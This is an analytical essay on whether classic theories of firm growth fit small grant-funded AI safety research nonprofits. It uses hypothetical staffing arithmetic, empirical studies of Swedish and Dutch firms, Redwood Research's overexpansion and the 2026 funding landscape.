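# Why theories of firm growth may misfit grant-funded AI safety research nonprofits

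## Theories of growth limits, and what a grant-funded research nonprofit is

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Universities and the companies that build these systems do some of this research, and small independent nonprofits do a good deal of it. METR, for example, tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research works on safeguards against models that act against their developers' wishes. These nonprofits sell little or nothing and rely on grants from foundations and wealthy donors.

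Donors who want more AI safety research have to judge how fast the nonprofits doing it can grow, and how large they can get before adding people stops helping. Economists and management writers have studied these questions for most of a century, but nearly always in other kinds of organizations, such as manufacturers, big software projects and armies. An organization's growth limit is whatever stops it from usefully adding people at a given time. A limit that holds in a chemicals company may not hold in a research charity of a dozen people.

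### Rate limits, size limits and the limit that binds

Growth can be limited in rate or in size. A rate limit caps how fast an organization can grow, whatever its final size. A size limit caps how large it can be and still work well, however slowly it grew. A company that can train ten recruits a year properly, but not fifty, has a rate limit, but it can still become large by growing slowly. A company where meetings take up most of the week once the staff passes two hundred has a size limit.

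Several limits on growth usually apply at once, and the one an organization reaches first is the binding limit. Easing any other limit does not allow more growth. For example, a hypothetical nonprofit has twelve people: three research leads, who can each choose a research direction and supervise others in it; seven researchers; and two operations staff, who handle payroll, contracts and hiring. Each lead can bring two newcomers a year up to speed, so the leads can handle six, but the organization has money for only four more salaries. Money is therefore the binding limit, and training each lead to handle three newcomers would not allow any more hires. If a new grant pays for eight salaries instead of four, the leads' time becomes the binding limit, at six hires.

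So a single grant can change which limit restricts growth, and someone who watches the organization for one year learns about only one limit. The example's staff of twelve is realistic, since independent safety nonprofits commonly employ between a handful of people and several dozen.

### Four theories

The economist Edith Penrose published *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* in 1959, after a stay at the Hercules Powder Company, a large American chemicals maker. Langlois (2024), in *Edith Penrose*, places the book in a period when big corporations run by salaried managers dominated business. Mahoney, in *50th Anniversary of Penrose (1959) Dynamic Resource-Based Approach*, explains her argument that expansion takes planning, which only managers who know the firm and one another can do. The firm cannot hire such managers from outside, because the knowledge comes from having worked there.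 It can hire newcomers, but existing managers have to spend time installing and instructing them. A firm that takes on people faster than they can gain experience becomes less efficient. Once the newcomers have settled in, the firm has more managers, and they have time to spare again. The theory therefore predicts that fast growth in one period slows growth in the next. Economists call this the Penrose effect, and several have tested it on company data.

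This limit applies only to how fast a firm can grow. Penrose saw no limit to a firm's size, as Pitelis (2009) explains in *Edith Penrose's 'The Theory of the Growth of the Firm' Fifty Years*. Pattit, Pattit and Spender (2024) note in *Edith T. Penrose* that she gave no measure of managers' capacity to produce growth and no testable account of how quickly they learn. Her book offers no way to derive a figure like the two newcomers per lead in the example above.

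Frederick Brooks managed the development of OS/360, an IBM operating system that had more than 1,000 people working on it at its peak. *The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975) proposed Brooks's law, which says that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Brooks admitted that this was an outrageous simplification. In his example, three programmers have four months to do a job estimated at twelve person-months, but the first quarter of the work takes two months instead of one. Nine person-months of work remain with two months left, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the next month training them, while the other two complete two person-months of work. More than seven person-months then remain, because dividing the job among five people instead of three wastes some of the work already done. The five people have only one month left, so the product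 will be as late as if nobody had joined.

Brooks distinguished two burdens of adding people: training and communication. Training is a rate limit because it takes time for each newcomer but then ends. The need to communicate continues, and it becomes a size limit when every part of a job must be coordinated with every other part. In that case, n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs that must keep in touch. The twelve-person nonprofit has 66 pairs. Adding four people would bring the total to 120, an 82% increase in pairs for a third more staff. Brooks contrasted this kind of work with reaping wheat, where workers don't need to talk and twice as many people finish in half the time.

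Span of control is the number of people one manager supervises directly. The classic argument for keeping it small is V. A. Graicunas's chapter in *Papers on the Science of Administration* (Gulick, Urwick and colleagues, 1937). Graicunas counted the supervisor's relationship with each subordinate, the relationships among the subordinates, and every grouping in which the supervisor might deal with them. For n subordinates, the total is n(2ⁿ⁻¹ + n − 1), which is 44 for four people and 100 for five. He concluded that a manager should have at most five subordinates and probably four. This conclusion is weaker than the algebra makes it look, because Graicunas built the limit of four into his assumptions. He assumed that a supervisor can keep track of 12 relationships among subordinates and 28 group relationships, which are exactly the totals for four subordinates.

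Spans vary much more in practice. Harter's *Span of Control*, written for the polling company Gallup, puts the American average at 12.1 direct reports in 2025, though a minority of very large teams raises that figure and the median is only five or six. Among managers who spend more than 40% of their time on their own work, as research leads may because they usually do research themselves, nearly half supervise fewer than five people. An organization with narrow spans can still grow by adding managers, and managers of managers, until nobody else is able to manage.

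The fourth theory is about knowledge. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined the term as a firm's ability to recognize the value of outside information, take it in and apply it commercially. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows. Students who have learned one programming language pick up the next more easily, and a laboratory that already works on a subject can make sense of other people's results in it. Hiring an expert gives a firm only part of this capacity, because somebody also has to know the firm's own needs and routines, which takes time on the job. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never catch up. These constraints limit how fast a firm can grow more than how large it can become.

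Cohen and Levinthal used data from 1,719 business units in 318 American manufacturing firms. Research spending rose more with the relevance of the basic sciences than with that of the applied sciences. Firms have to work harder to use findings from basic science, so this is what one would expect if they do research partly to learn from others. The result is direct evidence about research budgets but only indirect evidence about growth. Funders of nonprofits have since used "absorptive capacity" more loosely, to mean an organization's ability to spend more money well.

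### What the theories take from firms

These writers could mostly take four things about firms for granted, though their theories do not depend on all four equally. First, income rises with output, so a firm that makes more can sell more and pay for the next hire. Second, customers judge the product by whether they buy it, which is known as the market test. Third, the staff agree, at least roughly, on what they are trying to make. Fourth, a firm that loses a manager can find or train another.

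Penrose's theory relies a good deal on firms earning income by selling what they produce. She knew that raising capital and finding demand affect growth, and her study of Hercules (Penrose, 1960) granted that demand may dominate in the short run, but she regarded both as secondary to what happens inside the firm. Her reason, in Pitelis's account, was that a firm is a collection of resources not tied to any one product, so when one market fills up, it can use the same people and machines to make and sell something else. A charity is much less free to switch, because its purpose and its funders' terms limit what other work its staff can do, and having spare managerial time does not bring in the money to pay next year's salaries. Penrose's explanation of why firms grow at all also rests on profit, since managers expand when they see money to be made from underused resources.

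Penrose's limit on the rate of growth holds up better, because experienced members have to absorb newcomers in a hospital or a monastery just as they do in a chemicals company. The way a firm then recovers its capacity to grow may not carry over. It cannot hire managers from outside who already have experience in the firm, but it produces them by keeping newcomers until they have that experience. It is much less certain that a few years in a research group turn a researcher into someone who can set a research direction.

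Brooks's arithmetic applies with or without a profit motive, since twelve people make 66 pairs whoever pays them. It does require an agreed task, because a project can be late only against a schedule, and a manager can divide a job only after somebody has worked out its parts. The training Brooks describes also includes teaching newcomers the goals, strategy and plan of work, which the organization must already have settled. A nonprofit whose researchers pursue separate questions is a little more like Brooks's wheat field, where workers can reap without communicating, and may avoid much of the time spent on communication.

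Of the four theories, span of control is the least likely to misfit a grant-funded nonprofit, because it doesn't depend on having customers. For practical support, Graicunas cited a soldier, Sir Ian Hamilton, who thought that one person could manage between three and six others, and armies have no customers. The limit depends on whether subordinates' work overlaps. Graicunas noted that a British divisional commander in the First World War had six direct subordinates, but three of them led infantry brigades that had no regular dealings with one another. A research lead with six people on six unrelated projects similarly has few working relationships between subordinates to manage, though the lead still has to understand all six projects.

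The formal version of absorptive capacity fits these nonprofits least well, because its definition includes commercial use. The model assumes that firms do research to make a profit, and its main measure is research spending divided by sales, which is undefined for an organization with no sales. The underlying psychological claim, that people learn best what is close to what they already know, applies to anyone. But a firm eventually learns from sales whether an outside idea was worth adopting, while researchers at a nonprofit have to settle that by argument.

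### The nonprofit and its money

A nonprofit may take in more than it spends, but it may not pay the surplus out to the people who control it. Fisman and Hubbard (2003), in *The Role of Nonprofit Endowments*, treat this rule, the nondistribution constraint, as the defining feature of the nonprofit form. American tax law contains it as the ban on "inurement", according to Learning to Give's *Non-Distribution Constraint*. The rule allows reasonable salaries but not dividends.

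In 1980, the legal scholar Henry Hansmann explained why anyone would want an organization that cannot distribute its profits. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, still ranks his explanation as the leading economic one. Hansmann argued that when the people who pay cannot check what they are getting, a problem he called contract failure, they have reason to prefer an organization whose managers cannot keep the savings from doing a worse job. Safety research fits this well, since a donor who has paid for a year of it often cannot tell how good it was. But the ban on distributing profits also makes growth harder, because it leaves a nonprofit with no shares to sell. A young company can spend investors' money for years on the promise of later profit, while a nonprofit in the same position has to find another donor.

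The two main types of grant are restricted and unrestricted. A restricted grant pays for a purpose the donor names, such as one project or post, often within a fixed period. The organization can spend an unrestricted grant on anything that serves its mission. The difference matters for growth because a larger organization needs things that few donors ask for by name, such as an accountant, a recruiter, or a salary for someone whose project has not started. Unspent unrestricted money becomes the organization's reserves.

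An organization's runway is how long it can pay its staff with the money it has. Suppose the twelve-person nonprofit spends $250,000 a year per person, everything included, for a total of $3 million a year. With $4 million in unrestricted funds, it has a runway of sixteen months. Four more hires would raise the annual cost to $4 million and shorten the runway to twelve months. If the board insists on a year's runway, the nonprofit could not hire anyone else, even with money in the bank. This is one way to arrive at the limit of four hires in the earlier example.

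At most foundations, a staff member called a grantmaker studies an application and makes a recommendation, which a board or the donor approves. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the field's hiring, counts a few dozen grantmakers worldwide, many with little professional experience, and concludes that they cannot keep up with the work. For the nonprofits they fund, these few dozen people take the place of a firm's customers. The review also projects that technical research fellowships will turn out 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, yet it reports that organizations struggle to find senior researchers, research managers and heads of operations. A shortage of junior applicants is therefore unlikely to be what limits growth at many of these nonprofits.

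### A field without a paradigm

Many people in AI safety also doubt that their field has an agreed task, and they call it "preparadigmatic". The idea comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). A paradigm, in this sense, is a piece of past work that a whole research community accepts as its model for which problems are worth solving, which methods to use and what a solution looks like. Before a field has one, rival schools each start again from the foundations and disagree even about which facts are important. One of Kuhn's examples is the study of electricity in the early eighteenth century. Some investigators thought attraction was basic and repulsion a side effect, others thought the two were equally basic, and others cared most about how electricity ran through conductors. Benjamin Franklin's work eventually gave most of them a common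 starting point, so they could stop arguing about foundations and work on details.

John Wentworth, who works on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend), called the field preparadigmatic in a 2021 guide for independent researchers, and his colleagues commonly use the word too. It fits some parts of AI safety better than others, since people who test models for dangerous abilities share more of their methods than people who are trying to work out a theory of what goals are. The word isn't an insult, because the early electrical researchers Kuhn described included able scientists who made real discoveries. When an organization in a field without a paradigm wants to grow, somebody inside it has to supply new employees with an understanding of what counts as a problem and what counts as an answer, which they would otherwise have learned at university.

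## The managerial limit on growth, and which parts of it depend on profit

Penrose's argument about the rate of growth starts from how the people who already know the firm spend their working week. They spend most of it running the firm's current operations. Tan and Mahoney (2007), in *The Dynamics of Japanese Firm Growth in U.S. Industries*, explain that nobody else can do this work because experienced managers work as a team and reach decisions in ways too complicated to write down as instructions. These managers don't have to control every detail, but they do have to know about the firm's plans and approve them. They can use their remaining hours for growth.

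Managers use those spare hours both to plan an expansion and to teach the people hired for it. Most of the teaching happens face to face, and newcomers also depend on existing managers to give them work they can learn from. A firm that hires very quickly therefore has more people to teach and less time to teach them.

Managerial capacity recovers as newcomers gain experience and as existing managers develop routines for recurring problems. A firm that hires again before then uses up time it needs to develop its next experienced managers, which is why the Penrose effect predicts that growth will slow.

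### The arithmetic of absorbing newcomers

A simple formula, which is not Penrose's own, describes the teaching:

hires per year = (S ÷ c) × (52 ÷ d)

Experienced staff have S spare hours a week between them, and each newcomer needs c of those hours a week for d weeks. The organization can therefore teach S ÷ c newcomers at once and fit 52 ÷ d such groups into a year.

The twelve-person nonprofit and all its numbers are hypothetical. Suppose each of its three research leads has six spare hours a week, and four of its seven researchers have been there long enough to spare three hours each. Then S = 30 hours a week. If each newcomer needs 6 hours of teaching a week for 26 weeks, the staff can teach five people at a time and two groups a year, so the nonprofit can absorb 10 hires a year. If only the leads could teach, their 18 hours would allow six hires a year, as in the earlier example.

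In total, each newcomer takes 156 hours of experienced people's time, and the nonprofit has 1,560 such hours a year, enough to teach ten. If it receives a large grant and hires sixteen people in a year, teaching them takes 2,496 hours, 936 more than it has. If the staff won't take the time from their current research, the shortfall carries over and leaves only 624 hours for new people the following year, enough for four. Hiring sixteen people and then four gives the same total as hiring ten each year, but the nonprofit spends part of the two years paying people whom nobody has time to teach.

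This leaves out the capacity that newcomers add once they have settled in. If each can eventually spare an hour a week for teaching, ten hires raise S from 30 to 40, and the nonprofit can absorb thirteen people a year. But at an hour a week, a newcomer takes three years to replace the 156 hours, so one who leaves after two years has reduced the organization's capacity to grow.

The answer depends heavily on d, which is hard to know in advance. If newcomers need help for a year instead of six months, the nonprofit can absorb only five people a year. The formula also assumes that arrivals are spread out over the year. If all ten start in January, each gets only three hours of teaching a week, and they may take the whole year to learn what they could have learned by July.

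### Tests on Swedish and Dutch firms

Economists have tested for the managerial limit indirectly, by checking whether firms that grow fast in one year grow more slowly in the next, because company records don't show how many spare hours managers have. They separate organic growth (hiring people directly) from acquisitive growth (buying another firm and taking on its staff).

Lockett, Wiklund and Davidsson (2007), in *Re-examining And Extending Penrose's Growth Theory*, used a census of private Swedish firms that had at least 20 employees in November 1996, with records going back to 1987. They analysed the 6,433 firms that had grown over the period, because Penrose was writing about firms capable of growing. Past organic growth was associated with slower organic growth later, while acquisitions seemed to speed it up. In a fuller version covering 11,525 firms, which they published with Girma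 in 2011, a firm that grew 10 percentage points faster in one year had organic growth about 1 point slower in the next.

Lucini-Paioni, Desyllas and colleagues (2026), in *Acquisitive and Organic Growth in Penrose's Theory*, repeated the analysis on 144,705 Dutch firms from 2011 to 2019 and found a much larger slowdown, of 4.4 points for every 10. It was about 5 points among small firms, defined as those with fewer than eleven employees, and 3 among large ones. Many safety nonprofits are close to that small size, but the sample leaves out surviving firms that ended the period with fewer than 20 employees. When the analysis covered the previous four years of growth, the slowdown was 4.7 points after one year, then 1.3, 0.9 and 0.5 after two, three and four years. One would expect it to fade like this if newcomers eventually stop needing help.

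Some of this slowdown probably comes from the statistical method, so the results support Penrose less strongly than they appear to. Both studies compare a firm's growth in each year with the same firm's average. With only a few years of data, one very good year pulls up the average, and the other years then look slow even if growth is pure luck. In the simplest version of the method, a firm observed for T years whose growth is entirely random will appear to slow by 10/T points after growing 10 points faster. The Swedish firms have about nine observations each, which would produce a slowdown of 1.1 points, slightly more than Lockett et al. measured. The Dutch firms have about 4.2 each, which would produce 2.4 of the 4.4 points measured.

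This calculation is only rough, because the actual regressions also control for size, age and other things. Still, it suggests that the Swedish figure may contain little or no Penrose effect, and that the Dutch figure is larger partly because the data cover fewer years per firm. The rest of the Dutch slowdown is harder to attribute to the bias, which should affect all earlier years about equally, because the slowdown comes mostly in the first year. Temporary staff could explain some of that, since a firm of ten that takes on two people for a busy winter and lets them go in spring will have grown and then shrunk by a large proportion.

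Another, older reason for doubt comes from statistical work on company growth. Geroski surveyed this work in *The Growth of Firms in Theory and in Practice* and found that most of it shows growth rates to be random, which would make last year's growth a poor predictor of this year's. According to Lockett and colleagues, Geroski later argued that the costs of expanding cannot be very high if they have so little visible effect on growth.

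Even a real slowdown might come from a shortage of opportunities rather than of managers' time. Lockett and colleagues thought the more important cause was probably that firms use up the opportunities closest to what they already do. Penrose had assumed that opportunities were unlimited, which was easier to believe of manufacturers in the 1950s. Employment figures look the same whether a firm has run out of nearby opportunities or its managers have run out of time. But only a shortage of managers' time would be a reason to expect the same slowdown in a nonprofit that has more research ideas than people.

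### Tests where experienced managers were scarce

Tan and Mahoney came closer to testing the mechanism. They studied 118 investments that 92 Japanese manufacturers made in American industries between 1978 and 1990. For each, they compared staff growth in the first three years with staff growth in the next three.

On average, they found no Penrose effect. Operations that grew faster at first also grew slightly faster later: an extra 100 percentage points of early growth went with an extra 4 to 10 points of later growth, depending on the model. But fast early growth was followed by slower growth where the parent company had sent few expatriates relative to local staff, and by continued growth where it had sent many. These expatriates already knew the company and could train local recruits, so they are a fair stand-in for the insiders whose time Penrose thought was scarce.

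Fast early growth was also followed by slower later growth in American industries with erratic sales. Tan and Mahoney suggest that managers in such markets spend more time working out what is happening, which leaves less time to teach newcomers, who also find it harder to learn from experience. Operations were more likely to keep growing if the parent firm had a long history in Japan, perhaps because it had established routines to pass on. Experience in other foreign countries made no clear difference.

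These findings rest on a small sample, because missing data removed nearly two-thirds of the original 324 investments. The findings also rely on one-sided tests, which make it easier to find a significant result. Under the more usual two-sided test, the finding about erratic industries narrowly misses the 5% threshold. The finding about expatriates meets the threshold when tested alone, but not when all the conditions are in the same model.

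*Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context* (2005), a study of Japanese firms in America, found that fast growth hurt later growth in industries with high unionization, high globalization and a lot of tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down. Research depends heavily on tacit knowledge, so the Penrose effect is somewhat more plausible in a research group than in an average firm.

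Lai (2024), in *The Penrose Effect in a Global Semiconductor Industry*, reports the effect among 163 chip companies. Their average market share rose by about 0.8 percentage points a year in the early 2000s and then stopped rising. This is weak evidence of a limit on managers' time, since a company can also stop gaining market share because a competitor has made a better chip. Tan and Mahoney described the tests before theirs as supportive but not robust, and the later tests do little to change that assessment.

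### Insiders' time without profit

The need to teach newcomers does not depend on profit. A new researcher at a nonprofit has to learn why the group gave up on an earlier project, which of its results are doubtful, and whom to ask about what. Only people who were there can explain this. Redwood Research, for example, has described growing too fast. In a field without a paradigm, c and d may well be higher than in a firm, because newcomers also have to learn what counts as a good answer.

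Lucini-Paioni and colleagues expect AI to ease the managerial limit by helping managers solve problems and coordinate work, but they could not test this because their data end in 2019. In the formula, a newcomer who can put half of their questions to an AI system might need three hours of a colleague's time a week instead of six, which would double the number of hires.

Profit matters most after the newcomers have learned the job. In a firm, their work brings in income, so the capacity to absorb people and the ability to pay them tend to grow together. In the twelve-person nonprofit, ten hires at $250,000 each add $2.5 million to annual costs without adding any income. The nonprofit may be able to absorb thirteen more people the following year, but it can hire them only if a funder agrees to pay for them.

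Profit also gives managers a reason to use their spare time for growth, because much of what they know is worth more inside their own firm than outside it. Research leads can use that time to do more research themselves. In the example, absorbing ten people takes 1,560 hours, or about three-quarters of one experienced person's working year. That is well worth the time if the ten go on to do good work. But a nonprofit has no shareholders to object if the leads prefer their own projects, so it can stay below its managerial limit by choice.

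A firm that grows past the managerial limit also has a financial reason to slow down. If it hires sixteen people when it can absorb ten, its work gets worse or later, and its costs rise faster than its sales. Managers who foresee this slow down in advance. A nonprofit that hires too fast also ends up with badly taught newcomers, but its income stays the same until the next grant decision, which may be two years away. Nonprofits may therefore go further past the limit than firms do, though they may reach it less often because they have to find the money first. The Swedish and Dutch samples can't show whether this is true because they cover only commercial firms.

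### Mergers in place of acquisitions

A firm short of experienced managers can buy a company that already has some. Penrose accepted this, but thought that combining two firms would take up managers' time and might slow organic growth. Lockett and colleagues point out that her worry assumes that the buyer has no managers to spare and that the acquired firm brings none who can help. In their Swedish data, acquisitions were followed by faster organic growth.

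Lucini-Paioni and colleagues found a less encouraging result in the Netherlands, where acquisitions were associated with slower organic growth in the following year. The average effect was tiny, but it was more than ten times as large for small firms as for large ones. Acquisitions made two to four years earlier, however, were associated with faster growth. Dutch firms were also growing organically in 89% of the years in which they made an acquisition, compared with 42% for Swedish firms, so Dutch managers often had two sets of newcomers to deal with at once.

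The Dutch researchers also report that buying firms in moderately related industries helped the most. The differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, so this finding offers little guidance on which organizations should combine.

A nonprofit cannot grow by acquisition in the ordinary way, because nonprofits have no owners to sell them. But two nonprofits can merge if their boards agree, and a whole team can move from one organization to another. The nonprofit Resolution, for example, brought together researchers from the British government's AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus. Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* describes how five more researchers joined as a group and kept their own line of research. Donors have to fund this kind of growth. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* names that foundation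 as its only initial funder.

A team that arrives together avoids part of Penrose's limit. Its members have worked together, so they already know much of what new managers would have to learn, and some of them can teach. Suppose the twelve-person nonprofit merges with an identical one. S doubles to 60, and the merged organization can absorb 20 hires a year, the same number the two could absorb separately. If agreeing on pay, hiring and research plans takes up 15 of the 60 hours each week, the merged organization can absorb only 15 people in its first year.

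A merger therefore raises the limit for one organization without raising it for the field. That may be enough for a shareholder, who cares about one firm, but a donor who wants more safety research needs the merged organization to do something that its parts could not. Resolution's founders argue that a single organization will let researchers in different areas exchange ideas much faster and can spread the cost of security over more projects. They also concede that their recruiting may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers. They don't currently plan to hire people who need substantial mentoring, which keeps c and d low for Resolution but leaves that mentoring to other organizations.

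The evidence from firms is of limited help here because Lucini-Paioni and colleagues excluded mergers, the deals most like a union of two nonprofits. Mergers made up 12% of the deals they had first selected, but including them would have meant choosing arbitrarily which of the two firms had survived. Still, the experience of small Dutch buyers is a reason to expect a merged nonprofit to hire slowly in its first year.

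A nonprofit can also expand its work without absorbing new staff. Tan and Mahoney cite two studies in which American companies that franchised grew faster than companies that opened their own outlets. Company-owned outlets needed more of the parent company's managers. The nearest equivalent for a research nonprofit is to fund outside researchers, and Resolution has set aside a small budget for this. Its staff will have to choose whom to fund but won't have to spend six hours a week teaching each recipient.

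## Funding that arrives in large, irregular grants

A shop that hires another assistant can usually tell within a few months whether the extra sales cover the wage. A research nonprofit instead hires with money that a funder has already paid or promised. This money comes in a few large grants at irregular times, while salaries are due every month. After each grant, the leaders must either hire at once and risk being unable to pay staff when the money runs out, or save some of it and grow slowly.

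### Turning a grant into a hiring plan

Suppose the twelve-person nonprofit receives a $20 million grant to cover two years and has no other money. It now spends $400,000 a year per person, up from $250,000, because it needs more computing power and has to pay salaries closer to those at AI companies. At that rate, the grant can pay for 25 people for two years. If the nonprofit hires thirteen people on the first day, it will spend $10 million a year and have nothing left after two years.

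The nonprofit would hire the thirteen people gradually, which makes the funding cliff higher if its leaders still mean to spend the whole grant, because the money they save in the early months can pay for extra staff later. The nonprofit could grow evenly to 29 people over the first year and keep them all through the second. It would then be spending $11.6 million a year, so it would have to let four people go even if the grant were renewed on the same terms.

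A more cautious plan is to grow evenly to 17 people over the first year and stop there. The nonprofit then averages 14.5 people in the first year, costing $5.8 million, and has 17 in the second, costing $6.8 million. That leaves $7.4 million after two years, or about 13 months of runway.

The table compares the three plans. The last column shows how many people the nonprofit could employ for another two years if the funder renewed the grant at $10 million, half its original size, and the nonprofit also spent any money it had left.

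| Plan | Staff after two years | Money left | Runway | Staff after a half-size renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire 13 people at once | 25 | none | none | 12 |
| Grow to 29 over the first year | 29 | $0.2 million | 6 days | 12 |
| Grow to 17 over the first year | 17 | $7.4 million | 13 months | 21 |

A simple formula gives the steady staff that a grant can support:

staff = grant ÷ (cost per person × (years of the grant + years of runway wanted at the end))

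The nonprofit can employ 25 people if it plans to have no runway left when the two-year grant ends, 20 if it keeps six months of runway, and between 16 and 17 if it keeps a year. A board that insists on a year's runway therefore gives up a third of the staff it could have had.

The grant pays for 50 person-years of work under any of these plans, but the cautious one delays some of it. Under that plan, the nonprofit has done 31.5 person-years when the grant ends and can still pay for the other 18.5. How much the delay matters depends on how soon the research is needed. Luke Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, reports that many employees of leading AI companies increasingly expect AI to take over AI research within a year or two. If they are right, research that waits until 2029 may come too late to be useful.

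On the other hand, a nonprofit that has to break up its team loses the time it spent teaching people. At 156 hours of experienced colleagues' time per newcomer, teaching thirteen newcomers takes about 2,000 hours. A nonprofit with no reserves may lose its team even when the funder intends to renew. If the decision comes four months late, the nonprofit needs $3.3 million it doesn't have to keep paying 25 people. Since staff need notice, its leaders would have to decide on layoffs some months before the grant ends, probably without knowing whether the funder will renew.

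Under the cautious plan, the nonprofit hires five people in a year when its experienced staff could train ten, so money limits its hiring.

### Redwood Research

Redwood Research, founded in 2021, has both expanded quickly and contracted. Its main funder has been the foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. The foundation recommended four grants to Redwood in 2021, worth $9.42 million in total. In August 2022 it added $10.7 million over 18 months, and in 2023 it added $5.3 million. All of this funding was unrestricted. Roughly a third of the early money went to running Constellation, an office Redwood shared with other organizations.

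The next grants varied even more in size. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient's money, lists $1.1 million for Redwood's work with outside researchers, under a 2025 call for proposals. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood won a $36.6 million grant in November 2025. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of the field's funders, lists a newer grant of more than $70 million over two years. A firm with sales this irregular would also find it hard to plan.

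Redwood's research staff varied between six and fifteen people in its first two years. By early 2023 it had about ten researchers, after several rounds of layoffs and other departures. It had also changed direction more than once. It began with adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs designed to make it fail, and then turned to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. It temporarily brought in 30 to 50 junior people for one interpretability program.

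In 2023 Nate Thomas, then Redwood's chief executive, wrote that trying to scale up too quickly was Redwood's most important mistake so far. Thomas thought this had strained inexperienced managers, led to other mistakes and given some employees an unexpectedly bad time. Thomas also thought Redwood had grown too quickly partly because it was not very clear about what kind of research it was trying to produce.

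Redwood could hardly have made this error without the money, since a new organization with no customers cannot hire fifteen researchers on its own income, but the money may not have caused it. Thomas also wrote that Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra, who both worked at the funder, Open Philanthropy, had raised concerns about this several times. Thomas went ahead for fear that waiting for more clarity would slow Redwood's learning and deny people a chance to contribute, and a founder with a much smaller grant could reason the same way.

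Redwood was shrinking while Open Philanthropy was still supporting it, so the contraction doesn't look like a simple result of lost funding either. But Redwood also never received $6.6 million promised by a fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. That was more than half the size of the 2022 grant, and losing it may have contributed to some of the departures, although Thomas blamed management and unclear goals.

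The grants most likely allowed the error without causing it. A firm that doesn't know what it is making usually has trouble selling enough to pay for its next ten employees, and general support removed that obstacle for Redwood. But this is only one case, known mostly from one leader's account. Determining how much the money mattered would require comparing Redwood with similar groups that received less.

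The funder's advice has since changed. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* cited Redwood as an example of a grantee its grantmakers had encouraged to propose bigger plans. At $400,000 a person, $35 million a year would pay for nearly 90 people, about six times as many as Redwood's first research team had at its peak. Redwood may spend much of the money on computing or outside researchers instead, and it has had five years to learn how to manage people. Still, its new grants allow a far larger expansion than the one its leadership regretted.

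### Who has the money in 2026

Coefficient made 232 grants worth $409 million in 2025 through the two funds that cover AI safety, by Manifund's count. Muehlhauser, who works at Coefficient, expected it to move about $1 billion from Good Ventures into AI grants in 2026. Manifund gives the same figure for catastrophic risks in general, so some of the money may go to other risks, such as engineered pandemics. Individual grants range from $12,000 to the $160 million for Resolution, part of which is conditional.

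The other large funders are growing too. Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation to give $250 million in 2026, after nothing in 2025, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, to give $200 million, up from $60 million. The thirteen funders in the bulletin together account for about $1.85 billion, more than half of it from Coefficient. This total is rough because some funders pass money to one another and several figures are guesses.

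Total funding has grown, but it has not become more predictable. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, expected its main 2026 round to give out between $14 million and $28 million but recommended $63 million. Its organizers admitted that the process had caused confusion and delayed grant decisions. A newer fund, Lightcone Commons, planned a first round of $15 million to $25 million and now expects about $45 million. It had planned to have recommendations ready around October 23 but had published no results by November 1. Applicants will welcome the extra money, but they couldn't have hired anyone in advance by counting on it.

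A nonprofit can also run short of money while its main funder has plenty. In a reply to Muehlhauser, the writer Scott Alexander named five organizations, including METR, that he thought could put another $10 million to good use. Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave several reasons why good ones might still have funding gaps. Some want to rely less on Coefficient, and money from elsewhere is scarcer. Some could use more money well, but not as well as the next applicant. Others received a grant fairly recently, and Coefficient cannot reassess every grantee every few months. Still others are waiting for a grantmaker to have time. In the last two cases, funding is irregular even when money is abundant, because the date of a grant depends more on the funder's workload than on when the nonprofit is ready to hire.

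Much more money may be coming from the AI company Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, or about $75 billion at that price, into a fund for public benefit. Many of its 5,300 employees are likely to give as well, but they cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

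It is unknown how much of this money will reach safety nonprofits. Charities working on global health and animal welfare are also preparing for it. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic intends to keep much of its own AI safety research in-house and to use the fund for other kinds of giving. A nonprofit that hired this winter expecting Anthropic money would be relying on gifts that most of the donors cannot yet make.

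### When donors own the same kind of asset

Most of these donors have wealth that rises and falls with the value of AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation's main asset is a 26% stake in OpenAI, worth about $130 billion by Olson's figures. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who fund Good Ventures, invested early in Anthropic, though they moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025. According to Stan, funding for outside scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations.

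Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One respondent relayed Claude's estimate of 10% and thought the true figure was, if anything, higher. Chen also suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily invested in AI. Neither is strong evidence, since nobody has published these donors' full holdings. But even a 10% chance is a large risk for an organization whose whole payroll depends on the outcome.

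The usual protection is to have several funders. FAR.AI, another safety research nonprofit, obtained commitments of more than $30 million in 2025 from funders including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). This helps if one grantmaker loses interest, but less if a fall in share prices makes all the donors poorer in the same month. A funder such as the Astralis Foundation, which takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, offers better protection, but it expects to give only about $100 million in 2026.

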